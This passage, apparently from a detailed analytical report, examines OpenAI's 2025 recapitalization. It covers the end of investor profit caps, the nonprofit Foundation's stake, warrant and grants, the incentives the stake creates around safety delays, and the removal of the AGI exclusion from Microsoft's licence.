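Without a cap, the investor has a strong financial reason to want a rush for dominance. With the cap, that gamble is worth no more on average than careful development, and it usually pays nothing. The cap does not affect the smaller gamble, because the winning payout is below $100 billion. The objection is therefore right about ordinary commercial pressure, such as the pressure to launch a product before a competitor, but wrong about gambles for enormous profits.

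The yearly rise would have weakened this protection too. After ten rises, the $100 billion cap would have been $619 billion, and rushing for dominance would again have been worth about six times as much as developing carefully.

There is some evidence of commercial pressure well below the caps. Former OpenAI employees told Kahn that even Microsoft's 2019 investment had pushed the company towards commercial products and helped focus it on large language models at the expense of other research. Microsoft's return on that investment was capped at 20 times, and it had no vote on the board. Kahn did not name the former employees or say how many there were, but their account makes sense, since a partner that has collected almost nothing wants revenue whether or not its return is capped.

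The caps also did not entirely remove the motive to seek extreme profits. Those profits would have gone to the nonprofit, whose directors might have wanted them for charitable work but could not have kept the money themselves.

### Were the caps too high?

Critics raised this objection at once. TechCrunch wrote that a cap of 10 or 20 times the original investment might have served many of the same goals, and called it understandable that some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, the machine-learning researcher Irpan compared a return of 100 times to that on an early investment in "a really good startup", and wrote that only a "stupidly amazing" one would return more.

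The caps still looked remote in early 2023. According to documents Fortune had seen, OpenAI expected to lose $544 million in 2022. Kahn assumed it would make its first profit, $350 million, in 2024 and then double its profit every year. Even on these assumptions, which he called "hugely optimistic", he estimated that Microsoft would need about a decade to reach its cap. In the tenth year of his projection, OpenAI would earn $179 billion, far more than Apple.

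OpenAI's value then grew so quickly that the opposite objection became plausible, that a cap of 100 times was too low. If first-round investors had bought in at a $3 billion valuation, an uncapped $10 million stake would have been worth $2.8 billion at the March 2026 valuation, before dilution. New share issues would have had to reduce the investor's percentage by about 65% to bring the stake below its $1 billion cap. The $3 billion figure is an assumption, but at any similar starting value the cap would have reduced early investors' returns or come close to doing so.

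The comparison is firmer for Microsoft, whose new shares in October 2025 were worth more than the most it could have collected under its caps at the time. Its 27% of a $500 billion company was worth about $135 billion, while its three caps came to about $104 billion, including one yearly rise. The capped payments might also have taken many years to arrive. If the yearly rises had continued, the caps would have passed $135 billion in January 2027, but by March 2026 investors already valued the whole company at far more than $500 billion.

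Despite OpenAI's high valuation, nobody is known to have received enough money to reach a cap. Investors may have been too optimistic about OpenAI's future profits, but they buy and sell stakes based on those expectations, so by 2025 the caps were probably affecting what they would pay and which terms they would accept.

Irpan had also asked in 2019 what would stop OpenAI from later raising the cap from 100 times to 1,000 times. With a 20% yearly rise from 2025, the cap would have passed 1,000 times in 2037, but the recapitalization removed it in 2025.

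### Why OpenAI dropped the caps

In a May 2025 letter to employees, published by OpenAI, Altman argued that the capped-profit structure suited a world with one dominant AGI effort but not one with many AGI companies. If one company controlled AGI, it might earn trillions of dollars, and someone would have to decide who received the money. If several companies compete, competition may lower prices and leave more of the benefit with customers.

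Altman also wrote that OpenAI had not thought about products in its early days. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI likewise hoped to work out how to make money only after it had built safe AGI. A cap of 100 times the amount invested suits a company that will probably earn either nothing or an enormous amount. But by 2025 OpenAI had a large business selling ChatGPT, and it needed hundreds of billions of dollars to expand it.

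Obsolete finds this reasoning inconsistent. If competition makes extreme profits unlikely, the caps would rarely apply and would do investors little harm. Investors reportedly insisted on removing the caps, which suggests they thought OpenAI had a real chance of reaching them. OpenAI's lawyers blamed the unfamiliar structure as well as the capped returns, but Obsolete doubts that complexity bothered investors more than the caps did.

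But investors could have objected to the caps without expecting to reach them. A venture capital fund loses money on many of its investments and depends on a few enormous successes to make up for them, and a cap takes away part of the return from those successes. Even a small chance of reaching the cap is a reason to choose a rival that offers similar prospects without one. This supports OpenAI's claim that the caps made it harder to raise money. It also means that the nonprofit gave up something valuable when it exchanged its right to profits above the caps for ordinary shares worth about $130 billion.

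Altman's argument also addresses only the first purpose of the caps. Competition may prevent one company from taking most of the wealth from AGI, but it does not make investors more patient. When several companies are competing, a company can lose its lead by spending six more months on safety testing, so investors have more reason to oppose the delay. But a cap restrains only the company that has one, so if OpenAI had kept its caps and run short of money as a result, rivals with no caps might have built AGI first.

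## What did the nonprofit get for giving up profits above the caps?

The nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps in exchange for 26% of OpenAI Group's shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that could bring it more shares in 2040. Compared with the old structure, this leaves the nonprofit much richer if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large company, but much poorer if OpenAI becomes the most profitable company in history.

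### How the stake grew from $30 billion to $130 billion

In their May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers said the nonprofit's main charitable assets were its small capped stake and its claim to profits above the caps. The stake was about 2%, according to the 2023 report, and the claim had presumably never paid anything.

The price of giving up profits above the caps rose during 2025. In January, the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit might receive a stake worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain puts that at 9% of the company at the $340 billion valuation investors were then discussing, or 19% at the previous October's valuation of $157 billion. In February, Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. OpenAI called the bid a sham, and it is a poor guide to the value of the profit rights because a buyer would also have gained control of the company.

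By September, the plan was for the nonprofit's stake to "exceed $100 billion" (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* asked both attorneys general to reject that plan. The final stake was worth about $130 billion.

### The warrant

The Foundation has a warrant, which is a right to acquire shares at a price fixed in advance. It can use the warrant only if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold. The further the share price is above that level when the warrant expires after 15 years, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" but has not published the formula.

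An example shows how such a right usually works. Suppose a share costs $100 today, and a warrant lets its holder buy 100 shares for $1,000 each in 15 years. If the share price is $900 then, the warrant is worthless. If it is $1,500, the holder gains $500 per share, or $50,000, which the company could pay by handing over about 33 shares. At $2,000, the gain would be $100,000, or 50 shares.

OpenAI Group was valued at $500 billion in October 2025. If its share price rose tenfold from that point and it issued no new shares, it would be worth about $5 trillion. But it has issued shares since then. In March 2026, investors put in $122 billion at a valuation of $730 billion, not counting their money. If all of that money bought new shares, and OpenAI had issued few others since October, the share price had risen by about 46%. It would still have to rise almost sevenfold to reach ten times its October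 level, and the company would then be worth about $5.8 trillion.

### When would the old claim have paid more?

V is the total that OpenAI ever pays to all its owners, and C is the total of all the caps. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received nothing until V exceeded C, and roughly V − C after that. Under the new terms, it receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, which gives V = C ÷ 0.74.

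An OpenAI witness put the caps at a total of more than $250 billion, which would make the break-even point about $338 billion. With caps totalling $1 trillion, the break-even point would be about $1.35 trillion.

| Total payouts (V) | Old claim, caps of $250 billion | Old claim, caps of $1 trillion | 26% of payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $0 | $26 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $0 | $88 billion |
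| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $351 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The caps could plausibly have reached a total of $1 trillion. Eight annual increases of 20% would have been enough if they had applied to every cap, and new investors would have added more caps. If OpenAI had raised the $122 billion of March 2026 under the old rules, with returns limited to six times the investment, as in Microsoft's later deals, that round alone would have added $732 billion.

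The calculation leaves out the nonprofit's old 2% stake, which would have added a little to the old claim. It also does not account for dilution. If the Foundation now holds 22.3%, as Not For Private Gain estimates, the break-even points drop to about $322 billion and $1.29 trillion. Timing favors the new stake, because the nonprofit would have been last in line for most of the money under the old terms, perhaps decades from now, whereas a shareholder is paid whenever the other shareholders are.

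The table also leaves out the warrant, but the warrant could not make up the Foundation's shortfall at the highest payouts. Even if the caps totaled $1 trillion, the Foundation would need 90% of $10 trillion in payouts to match the nonprofit's old claim.

OpenAI says the stake and warrant position the Foundation to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Microsoft started with a slightly larger stake, about 27%, so if neither sells shares, the Foundation will benefit most only if the warrant pays out. For that to happen, OpenAI must be worth trillions of dollars, and at that valuation the old terms would probably have given the nonprofit most of the profits.

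### Why the valuation cannot settle it

V in the formula is the total amount OpenAI eventually pays out. OpenAI's $500 billion valuation is a different quantity: what investors would pay today for all the company's future payouts. They average over good and bad outcomes and pay less for money that will arrive late. Using the valuation as V, with caps of $250 billion, would give a misleading value of $250 billion for the old claim, nearly twice the value of the new shares.

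Two imaginary companies will each pay out $500 billion on average. If we ignore the wait for the money and investors' dislike of risk, each is worth $500 billion today.

| What the company will pay out | Average old claim, caps of $250 billion | Average old claim, caps of $1 trillion | Average for 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion for certain | $250 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
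| A 5% chance of $10 trillion, otherwise nothing | $488 billion | $450 billion | $130 billion |

At the same company valuation, the nonprofit's old claim to profits above the caps could be worth anywhere from nothing to almost the whole company, depending on how much of that valuation came from a small chance of enormous profits. The nonprofit would receive nearly every extra dollar above the caps, but it would lose almost nothing if profits fell further below them, because it was not going to be paid anyway.

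### The case that the nonprofit was underpaid

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the harshest critic of the exchange, estimates in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion and plausibly more than $500 billion. In an earlier post, which Transformer summarised, he argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with over half the shares.

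Mowshowitz leaves the full calculation to others, but he cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the caps added up to about $272 billion. If that estimate is right and payouts were certain to total $500 billion, the nonprofit's old claim was worth $228 billion and its new shares $130 billion, a loss of $98 billion. The loss would be $250 billion if payouts totaled about $705 billion, and $500 billion if they totaled about $1.04 trillion. Mowshowitz had in mind reports that OpenAI hoped to go public at a valuation of $1 trillion.

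His lower estimate looked better five months later, when investors valued the company at $730 billion before adding their own money. But removing the caps may have caused some of that increase, and it would be wrong to count that part as something the nonprofit already owned.

Mowshowitz's main argument is that most of the money OpenAI might ever make lies in unlikely futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion. He quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Mowshowitz rightly calls it "deeply silly" to base a valuation on that number. But if OpenAI did pay out that much, the nonprofit's 26% would be about $8 trillion, while its old claim, with caps totaling $250 billion, would have been over $30 trillion.

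He also disputes that OpenAI had to remove the old caps to raise new money, arguing that it could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps for earlier ones, including Microsoft. He doubts that investors who had bought in at valuations under $200 billion would have demanded refunds when the company was worth $500 billion.

This is a good objection to OpenAI's public explanation. The conditions that recent investors set may explain why they had to get ordinary shares, but not why Microsoft had to get them for its 2019 investment. Perhaps Microsoft would not have agreed to the rest of the plan without them. Investors might also have valued the company at less than $500 billion if they had expected the caps to stay, which would have made a refund more attractive.

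Not For Private Gain, which is more cautious, would welcome the exchange if the shares and warrant roughly matched the expected value of the old claims, based on the financial projections OpenAI shows investors. The group thought this unlikely but could not check, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the details of the caps at the time nor the terms of the warrant.

### The case that the exchange was fair

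OpenAI answers that independent financial advisers helped the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Two attorneys general also examined the deal, and the Delaware Department of Justice hired its own lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse it.

California's approval is weaker evidence that the price was fair. The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The memorandum states that the office relied "solely" on OpenAI's information and representations, and it reserves the office's rights in case the information was wrong or incomplete.

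Delaware's review deserves more weight because Moelis worked for the state. But in her announcement, Jennings gave no value for the old claim and did not explain how Moelis treated the small chance of enormous profits, which is what the two sides disagree about. Bankers also usually call a price fair if it falls within a reasonable range, even if a tougher negotiator could have got more.

In their May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers defend the exchange on different grounds, arguing that the nonprofit would gain "more immediate access to capital" to spend on its mission. They wrote this months before anyone announced the 26% figure, so their argument supports holding ordinary shares but not any particular number of them.

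The Foundation valued its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing, which allows a rough test of whether the nonprofit got a fair price. If these rights are the warrant and were worth about as much in October, the whole package was worth about $157 billion. Assuming payouts were certain to total $500 billion, that would have been a fair price if the caps totalled $343 billion, since the nonprofit would have received the remaining $157 billion. The caps may well have totalled that much, because at least one large cap was rising every year and later investors may have added more.

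But OpenAI's payouts are uncertain, and that uncertainty made the nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps more valuable. Even with caps of $1 trillion, a 2% chance of $10 trillion in payouts would have made the claim worth $180 billion on average, before discounting for the wait. The nonprofit therefore probably gave up more than it received. Most of the loss would come if OpenAI became richer than any company has ever been, which is when it had originally promised to share the wealth.

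### What the Foundation owns now

The nonprofit's old claim to profits above the caps could not have funded any grants until OpenAI had paid out hundreds of billions of dollars to others. The nonprofit started 2025 with only about $14 million on hand. Now that it holds ordinary shares, it can raise money by selling them whenever it finds a buyer.

The New York Times obtained the Foundation's first tax filing since the recapitalization. A long extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) gives the position on 31 December 2025:

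| Asset | Value |
|---|---|
| Shares in OpenAI Group | $140.2 billion |
| Rights to further shares | $26.8 billion |
| Total | about $167 billion |

This makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. Its old claim was also worth a great deal but had no market price, so the jump from $14 million does not measure what it gained from the exchange.

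It is unclear how much of the company the Foundation owns today. Not For Private Gain estimates 22.3%. An ownership table that circulated online in April gave 25.8%, but Parameter, a news site, notes that it appears to have been compiled from public filings and private share sales. CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI* reports that Microsoft's accounts for its 2026 financial year still put its own stake at 27%. That percentage may date from October 2025, because the accounts value the stake at $135 billion, which is what it was worth then. It is therefore weak evidence that there has been little dilution since.

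At a company valuation of $852 billion, 22.3% would be worth $190 billion and 25.8% about $220 billion. Dilution by itself need not make the Foundation poorer. Just before the March investment, its 26% of a $730 billion company was also worth $190 billion. Afterward it owned a smaller share of a company with more cash, but it had lost part of its claim on later growth and some of its votes.

### How much has it given away?

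The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little compared with its wealth, though the amount is rising fast. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, according to its tax filing. Nearly all of that came from one programme, the People-First AI Fund. The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists $40.5 million for 208 community organisations in December 2025, a second round of $9.5 million, and a further $50 million committed for 2026. Recipients in the first round could spend the money as they chose.

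In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in curing diseases, the effects of AI on jobs, "AI resilience" (preparing society for the risks that AI creates) and community programmes. By early December, the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars. Some of the planned spending counts towards the $25 billion it promised in October 2025, without setting a deadline, for health and AI resilience.

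One billion dollars is about 0.6% of $167 billion. American law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so the rule does not apply. *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, also points out that much of the foundation's wealth exists only on paper, an excuse that most rich charities lack.

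A stock market listing would make selling shares much easier. The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, a 22.3% stake would be worth $223 billion, before any dilution from the listing.

Critics also question whether the grants will serve the public or the company. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of California nonprofits, asked in the Chronicle whether this is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Not For Private Gain says the Foundation might avoid funding safety research that could expose risks in OpenAI's own models, and might prefer job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT. The amounts announced so far don't show whether the Foundation is favoring the company, and judging that would require knowing which safety researchers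 it turned down.

### Does owning shares make the Foundation want speed?

The Foundation is supposed to restrain OpenAI Group when profit and the mission conflict, yet nearly all its wealth depends on OpenAI Group's share price. Suppose delaying a model by six months for safety tests would cut the company's value by 2%, or $17 billion. With 22.3% of the shares, the Foundation would lose $3.8 billion, almost four times what it planned to spend in its first full year of grants. With its old 2% stake, it would have lost about $340 million, plus some of the value of its claim to profits above the caps, which was distant and might never have paid anything.

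So the exchange did give the nonprofit a stronger reason to care about ordinary commercial success. It also gave it less reason to favour extreme gambles. Compare two plans that would pay out the same amount on average:

| Plan | Average old claim, caps of $250 billion | Average for 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Careful: $250 billion for certain | $0 | $65 billion |
| Reckless: a 10% chance of $2.5 trillion, otherwise nothing | $225 billion | $65 billion |

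Under the old terms, a nonprofit that cared only about money would have chosen the reckless plan. As an ordinary shareholder, it has no financial reason to prefer either plan. The caps made investors less eager for such gambles, but they gave the nonprofit, which was supposed to be the cautious party, a financial reason to take them. Critics who regret the loss of the old claim rarely mention this drawback.

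The warrant brings some of that problem back by rewarding large risks, because it pays nothing if the share price rises ninefold and a great deal if it rises twentyfold. Not For Private Gain warns that it will also encourage speed and bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models. The reward for taking large risks is a more serious concern than speed, which seems a little overstated. By OpenAI's description, the payout depends on the share price when the warrant expires, so speed would help only if an early lead lasted. Reaching the tenfold mark in 2030 would earn nothing extra if the price had fallen back by 2040.

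Two things weaken these incentives. The Foundation's directors cannot keep its money, and the mission-only rule on safety and security bars OpenAI Group's directors from considering the Foundation's financial interest as a shareholder. But because the Foundation is a charity, a director could argue that its loss is a loss to the mission, since $3.8 billion would pay for a great deal of medical research. The certificate bars directors from protecting an investor's profits, but it is less clear that it bars them from protecting a charity's ability to do good.

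No public evidence shows that the Foundation's wealth has influenced a safety decision. The Foundation could reduce the temptation by selling shares and investing the money elsewhere, as large charities often do, but it would lose votes that help protect directors from removal. A large enough sale would also take years, during which the Foundation would want the share price to stay high.

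## Is artificial general intelligence still kept out of commercial hands?

AGI is no longer kept out of commercial hands. Before October 2025, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached it. Microsoft's rights now last through 2032 and include models made after AGI. Since April 2026, declaring AGI no longer affects what OpenAI pays Microsoft. A declaration might still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods, but the companies have not said so.

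### Where the exclusion came from

The first public sign of the exclusion came in July 2019, four months after the capped-profit company launched, when Microsoft invested its first $1 billion. OpenAI needed money for computing but thought that building a product would change its focus. It announced that it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (OpenAI, 2019). Only the term "pre-AGI" implied that the licences would not cover AGI.

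Greg Brockman told Kahn by email that week that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse if a licence harmed the mission (*How OpenAI … Got Into Bed With Microsoft*, 2019). On this account, the nonprofit could withhold a dangerous model from Microsoft even if it fell well short of AGI.

The 36-page contract became public only as an exhibit in the Musk trial. Its definition of AGI, quoted in Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), matches the Charter's almost word for word.

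OpenAI's clearest public statements came years later. In his May 2023 Senate testimony, which Not For Private Gain quotes, Altman said that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". OpenAI's structure page, as Fortune (2024) quoted it that July, was more precise: the board "determines when we've attained AGI", and such a system "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". IP (intellectual property) here means models, code and confidential methods.

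Altman explained the reason for such a rule in 2020, when he said that a company that built AGI might capture "all future value in the universe" and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". The New York Times later reported, citing 19 unnamed people at OpenAI, that Microsoft would lose access once OpenAI reached AGI. heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, which relays the report, describes the clause as a way to stop Microsoft from misusing the technology.

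The exclusion limited Microsoft, but reserving AGI for the nonprofit had little other effect at the time. The nonprofit managed the whole business, so it already governed ChatGPT and would have governed AGI in the same way. The reservation would have mattered much more after the recapitalization, when the nonprofit stopped managing the company, because AGI could have been the one technology that the Foundation still ran directly. But OpenAI's structure page no longer mentions the reservation.

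### When is a system AGI?

OpenAI has described AGI in several ways:

| Where | What counts as AGI |
|---|---|
| Charter (2018) and Microsoft contract (2019) | Highly autonomous, and better than humans at most economically valuable work |
| Announcement of Microsoft's investment (July 2019) | Masters a field to the level of a world expert, and masters more fields than any one person |
| Agreement with Microsoft (2023), as reported | Could earn the early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion |
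| Altman's Senate testimony (May 2025) | Handles increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields" |

A system could easily meet some of these descriptions but not others. For example, it might write software, prove theorems and diagnose illness as well as the best specialists, but be unable to cook, lay bricks or lift a patient. That system would meet the descriptions from July 2019 and May 2025. Whether it met the Charter's would depend on how much economically valuable work is physical, and on whether the board thought physical work should count.

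The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points to further difficulties. Companies may have to use a system widely before anyone can compare it with human workers, and legal or ethical limits may slow that use. If the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, for example, a system could be better than any doctor and still do little of a doctor's paid work. The economic value of many jobs is also hard to define.

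Because the definition was so loose, it mattered who applied it. Before October 2025, the nonprofit's directors did. Microsoft might have had a say, because Brockman told Kahn that it was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board, though it had not used that right by July 2019. The rule against voting on conflicts covered directors with financial stakes in the capped-profit company, so a Microsoft executive with no personal stake might have been free to vote on whether Microsoft's licence should end.

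### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a financial test for AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, reproduces the key passage. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could collect. Documents that OpenAI gave investors put this at about $100 billion.

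The figure is consistent with the profit caps that emerged in Musk's lawsuit. Excluding the employees' $150 billion, those caps allowed the early investors about $100 billion in total, including $92 billion for Microsoft.

The test therefore placed AGI at the point where OpenAI could earn enough to pay these investors, including Microsoft, in full. Under the Charter's definition, Microsoft might have lost access to AGI after collecting almost nothing, so a company about to invest $10 billion had good reason to ask for a financial test. But the test made the end of the licence depend on investors' returns, although the exclusion was meant to keep AGI from those investors.

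Accounts differ on how the financial test worked. According to heise online, a model had to actually generate $100 billion in profit, which accountants could check. The wording in Willison's post requires only the ability to generate it, so the board would have to forecast a system's earnings. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the financial test was added to the definition based on human work. If so, a system had to pass both tests, and the new one could only delay a declaration of AGI.

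Suppose OpenAI builds a system that can run a biology laboratory by itself, and decides not to sell it because it can also design weapons. If the test required actual profits, the system would not count as AGI, because it earns nothing, and the exclusion would not keep it from Microsoft, even though this is the kind of system that most needs the safeguard. The test could also fail if several companies built equally capable systems and competed on price until none earned very much. A board free to use its own judgement could have recognised AGI in either case.

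The delay could have been long. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. If it then made $20 billion a year, its total profit would have reached $100 billion at the end of 2033.

The target may also have been rising. Microsoft's 2023 cap was due to rise by 20% a year, so the early investors' maximum would have reached about $144 billion in 2027. California Insider describes a January 2023 Microsoft board memo that applied the increase to the whole $92 billion and added inflation. On those terms, the 2027 figure would be at least $167 billion. If the contract tied AGI to the investors' maximum rather than a fixed sum, each increase would have made AGI harder to declare.

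The Decoder also cites a source who claimed that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If that was true, little remained of the AGI exclusion even before the recapitalization. But when OpenAI announced its new agreement with Microsoft in October 2025, it listed rights to post-AGI models among the changes, which suggests that Microsoft previously lacked them.

### The October 2025 terms

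Microsoft and OpenAI signed the new agreement as part of the recapitalization. OpenAI (2025) set out when each of Microsoft's rights would end:

| Microsoft's right | When it would end |
|---|---|
| To use OpenAI's models and products, including those made after AGI | After 2032 |
| To be the only company with such rights, and the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API | At AGI |
| To use OpenAI's research methods | When a panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
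| To receive a share of OpenAI's revenue | When a panel verified AGI |

An API lets other companies' software use a model, and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, hosted OpenAI's API. Transformer reported that the revenue share was roughly 20%.

Under the old rule, a declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's access. Under the new terms, shown in the first row of the table, Microsoft would keep the models it already had and get later ones too. The only published condition is that its rights to models made after AGI come "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not explain which guardrails would be appropriate or who would decide.

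The independent expert panel's role was limited to verifying OpenAI's declaration of AGI. OpenAI did not name the panel's members or explain who would appoint them, and Transformer found it unclear which definition of AGI the panel would use.

This arrangement protected Microsoft more than the public. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, because doing so could free it from sharing its revenue, and the panel could refuse to confirm such a declaration. But if OpenAI built AGI and didn't declare it, nothing in the announcement let the panel act on its own.

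The nonprofit's board also lost its published role in deciding when AGI has been reached. On its old structure page, OpenAI left this decision to "the board", but the new terms refer only to a declaration "by OpenAI". That could mean the directors of OpenAI Group, who must weigh shareholders' interests unless they treat the question as one of safety and security.

Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's research until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, and OpenAI counts models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research. If the Safety and Security Committee had blocked the release of a dangerous model and OpenAI had kept it for internal use, Microsoft might still have had a right to it. OpenAI has not explained whether the committee's power to halt a release also covers giving a model to Microsoft.

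Microsoft could now also pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. These limits were loose, since OpenAI described them as "significantly larger" than the systems that companies then used to train leading models. The agreement therefore gave a commercial company a second route to AGI, because Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology to try to build it first instead of waiting for OpenAI to do so.

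### The April 2026 amendment

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it "remains the same". They wanted to reassure people about OpenAI's new funding and its partnership with Amazon, a cloud-computing rival of Microsoft. They changed the agreement on 27 April 2026.

Under the new terms listed by Microsoft (2026), OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, but up to a total limit and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI could now license them to others. OpenAI could also sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

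The announcement does not mention AGI, but several observers concluded from its phrase about "technology progress" that the AGI clause was gone. Willison said so the same day, and The Decoder and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows Microsoft, agreed.

They are right about the money, because verified AGI would previously have ended the revenue share and now would have no effect on it. Exclusivity no longer depends on AGI either, because Microsoft has given it up.

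Microsoft's future access to OpenAI's research is less certain. Under the October terms, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential methods once AGI was verified, but the April announcement does not mention those rights. If the old provision survives, a declaration in 2027 could still end that access up to four years early. The announcement also does not mention the expert panel or the limits on Microsoft's own AGI work. Those limits applied only before a declaration, so if they survive, declaring AGI might give Microsoft more freedom, whereas under the 2019 clause it would have reduced Microsoft's rights.

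The amendment seems to have come out of a commercial dispute. Directions on Microsoft recounts that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's chips. Microsoft hinted that it might contest the deal but did not go to court. The amendment let OpenAI work freely with Amazon and gave Microsoft payments it could count on through 2030. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft publicly discussed what the change meant for control of AGI.

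### What if OpenAI declares AGI in 2027?

Suppose that in January 2027 OpenAI has a system that does most paid work better than people and brings in $50 billion of revenue a year, and OpenAI declares it to be AGI. Altman has predicted AGI by the end of 2026, so this is not a remote prospect.

| Question | Terms before October 2025 | Terms since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it is AGI? | The nonprofit's board, reportedly subject to the $100 billion test | OpenAI, perhaps with the expert panel |
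| May Microsoft use it? | Only if the nonprofit agrees to a new licence | Yes, through 2032 |
| Does Microsoft get a share of the revenue? | Apparently not | Yes, through 2030, up to an undisclosed limit |
| Who gets the profits? | Investors and employees up to their caps, then the nonprofit | All shareholders, in proportion to their shares |

Under the old terms, the nonprofit's directors would first have had to agree that the system was AGI. If the $100 billion test required actual profits, they could not have agreed to that in 2027, however capable the system was. If it required only the ability to earn those profits, the directors could have relied on a forecast, and Microsoft would probably have disputed that forecast.

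Once the board had made its decision, Microsoft would have kept its licences to earlier models but had no right to the new one. The nonprofit could have sold access to the new system, offered it cheaply to hospitals and schools, or refused to release it. Not For Private Gain suggests that the nonprofit could also have transferred control to a government body. If the nonprofit had chosen to sell AGI, Microsoft could still have profited as an investor, up to its caps.

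Under the present terms, Microsoft could put the system into its own products. OpenAI would also owe Microsoft 20% of its revenue, which comes to $10 billion a year, or $40 billion from 2027 through 2030, unless the payments reached the limit first. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have owed nothing on revenue earned after the panel's verification. The April amendment could therefore be worth up to $40 billion to Microsoft in this example.

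OpenAI Group's directors would decide how to sell an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system, while the safety committee could stop its release. The Foundation could replace the directors if it disliked their plans, but a declaration that AGI had been achieved would give the Foundation no new powers.

When billions of dollars depended on the word "AGI", OpenAI had a reason to use it too early and Microsoft to resist it for too long. OpenAI can now describe its systems more honestly, because the description has little effect on what it owes. But nobody is now required to reconsider who should have AGI when it arrives.

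### How much protection did the old clause give?

In written testimony to the Senate, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" (Altman, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*). A weak definition makes a poor trigger for a contract worth billions, but directors and judges often apply loose standards, such as whether a decision was reasonable. They can do so because someone has the authority to decide. The nonprofit's board had that authority, and the vagueness even helped the board, at least until Microsoft took the matter to court.

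Willison quotes a story that the columnist Matt Levine made up in 2023, in which the nonprofit builds AGI, pays its investors their capped return and cuts them off, leaving them with "no legal recourse". In practice, a company that had invested $13 billion would surely have used lawyers to contest the loss of the technology.

Critics also saw the clause as a bargaining tool. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's power to declare AGI looked like leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI might well have used a safeguard meant for humanity to get out of an expensive contract. But the same leverage could have served the mission, because the nonprofit had few other ways to pressure its largest investor and supplier. Microsoft's job offers in November 2023 had shown how much pressure Microsoft could put on the nonprofit.

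OpenAI probably gave up that leverage in exchange for Microsoft's support for the recapitalization, though neither company has called this a trade. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement begins with that support and then lists Microsoft's rights to models made after AGI. If it was a trade, the nonprofit gave up one of the 2019 safeguards partly to get its investor's consent to replacing others.

The clause also let the nonprofit decide whether to sell AGI, and to whom, but never committed it to keeping AGI off the market. In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would put off seeking profits until after AGI. That July, the company told Kahn that AGI was certain to be worth many times Microsoft's cap, so most of the value would go to humanity. Both statements assume that AGI would earn money and that investors would get some of it.

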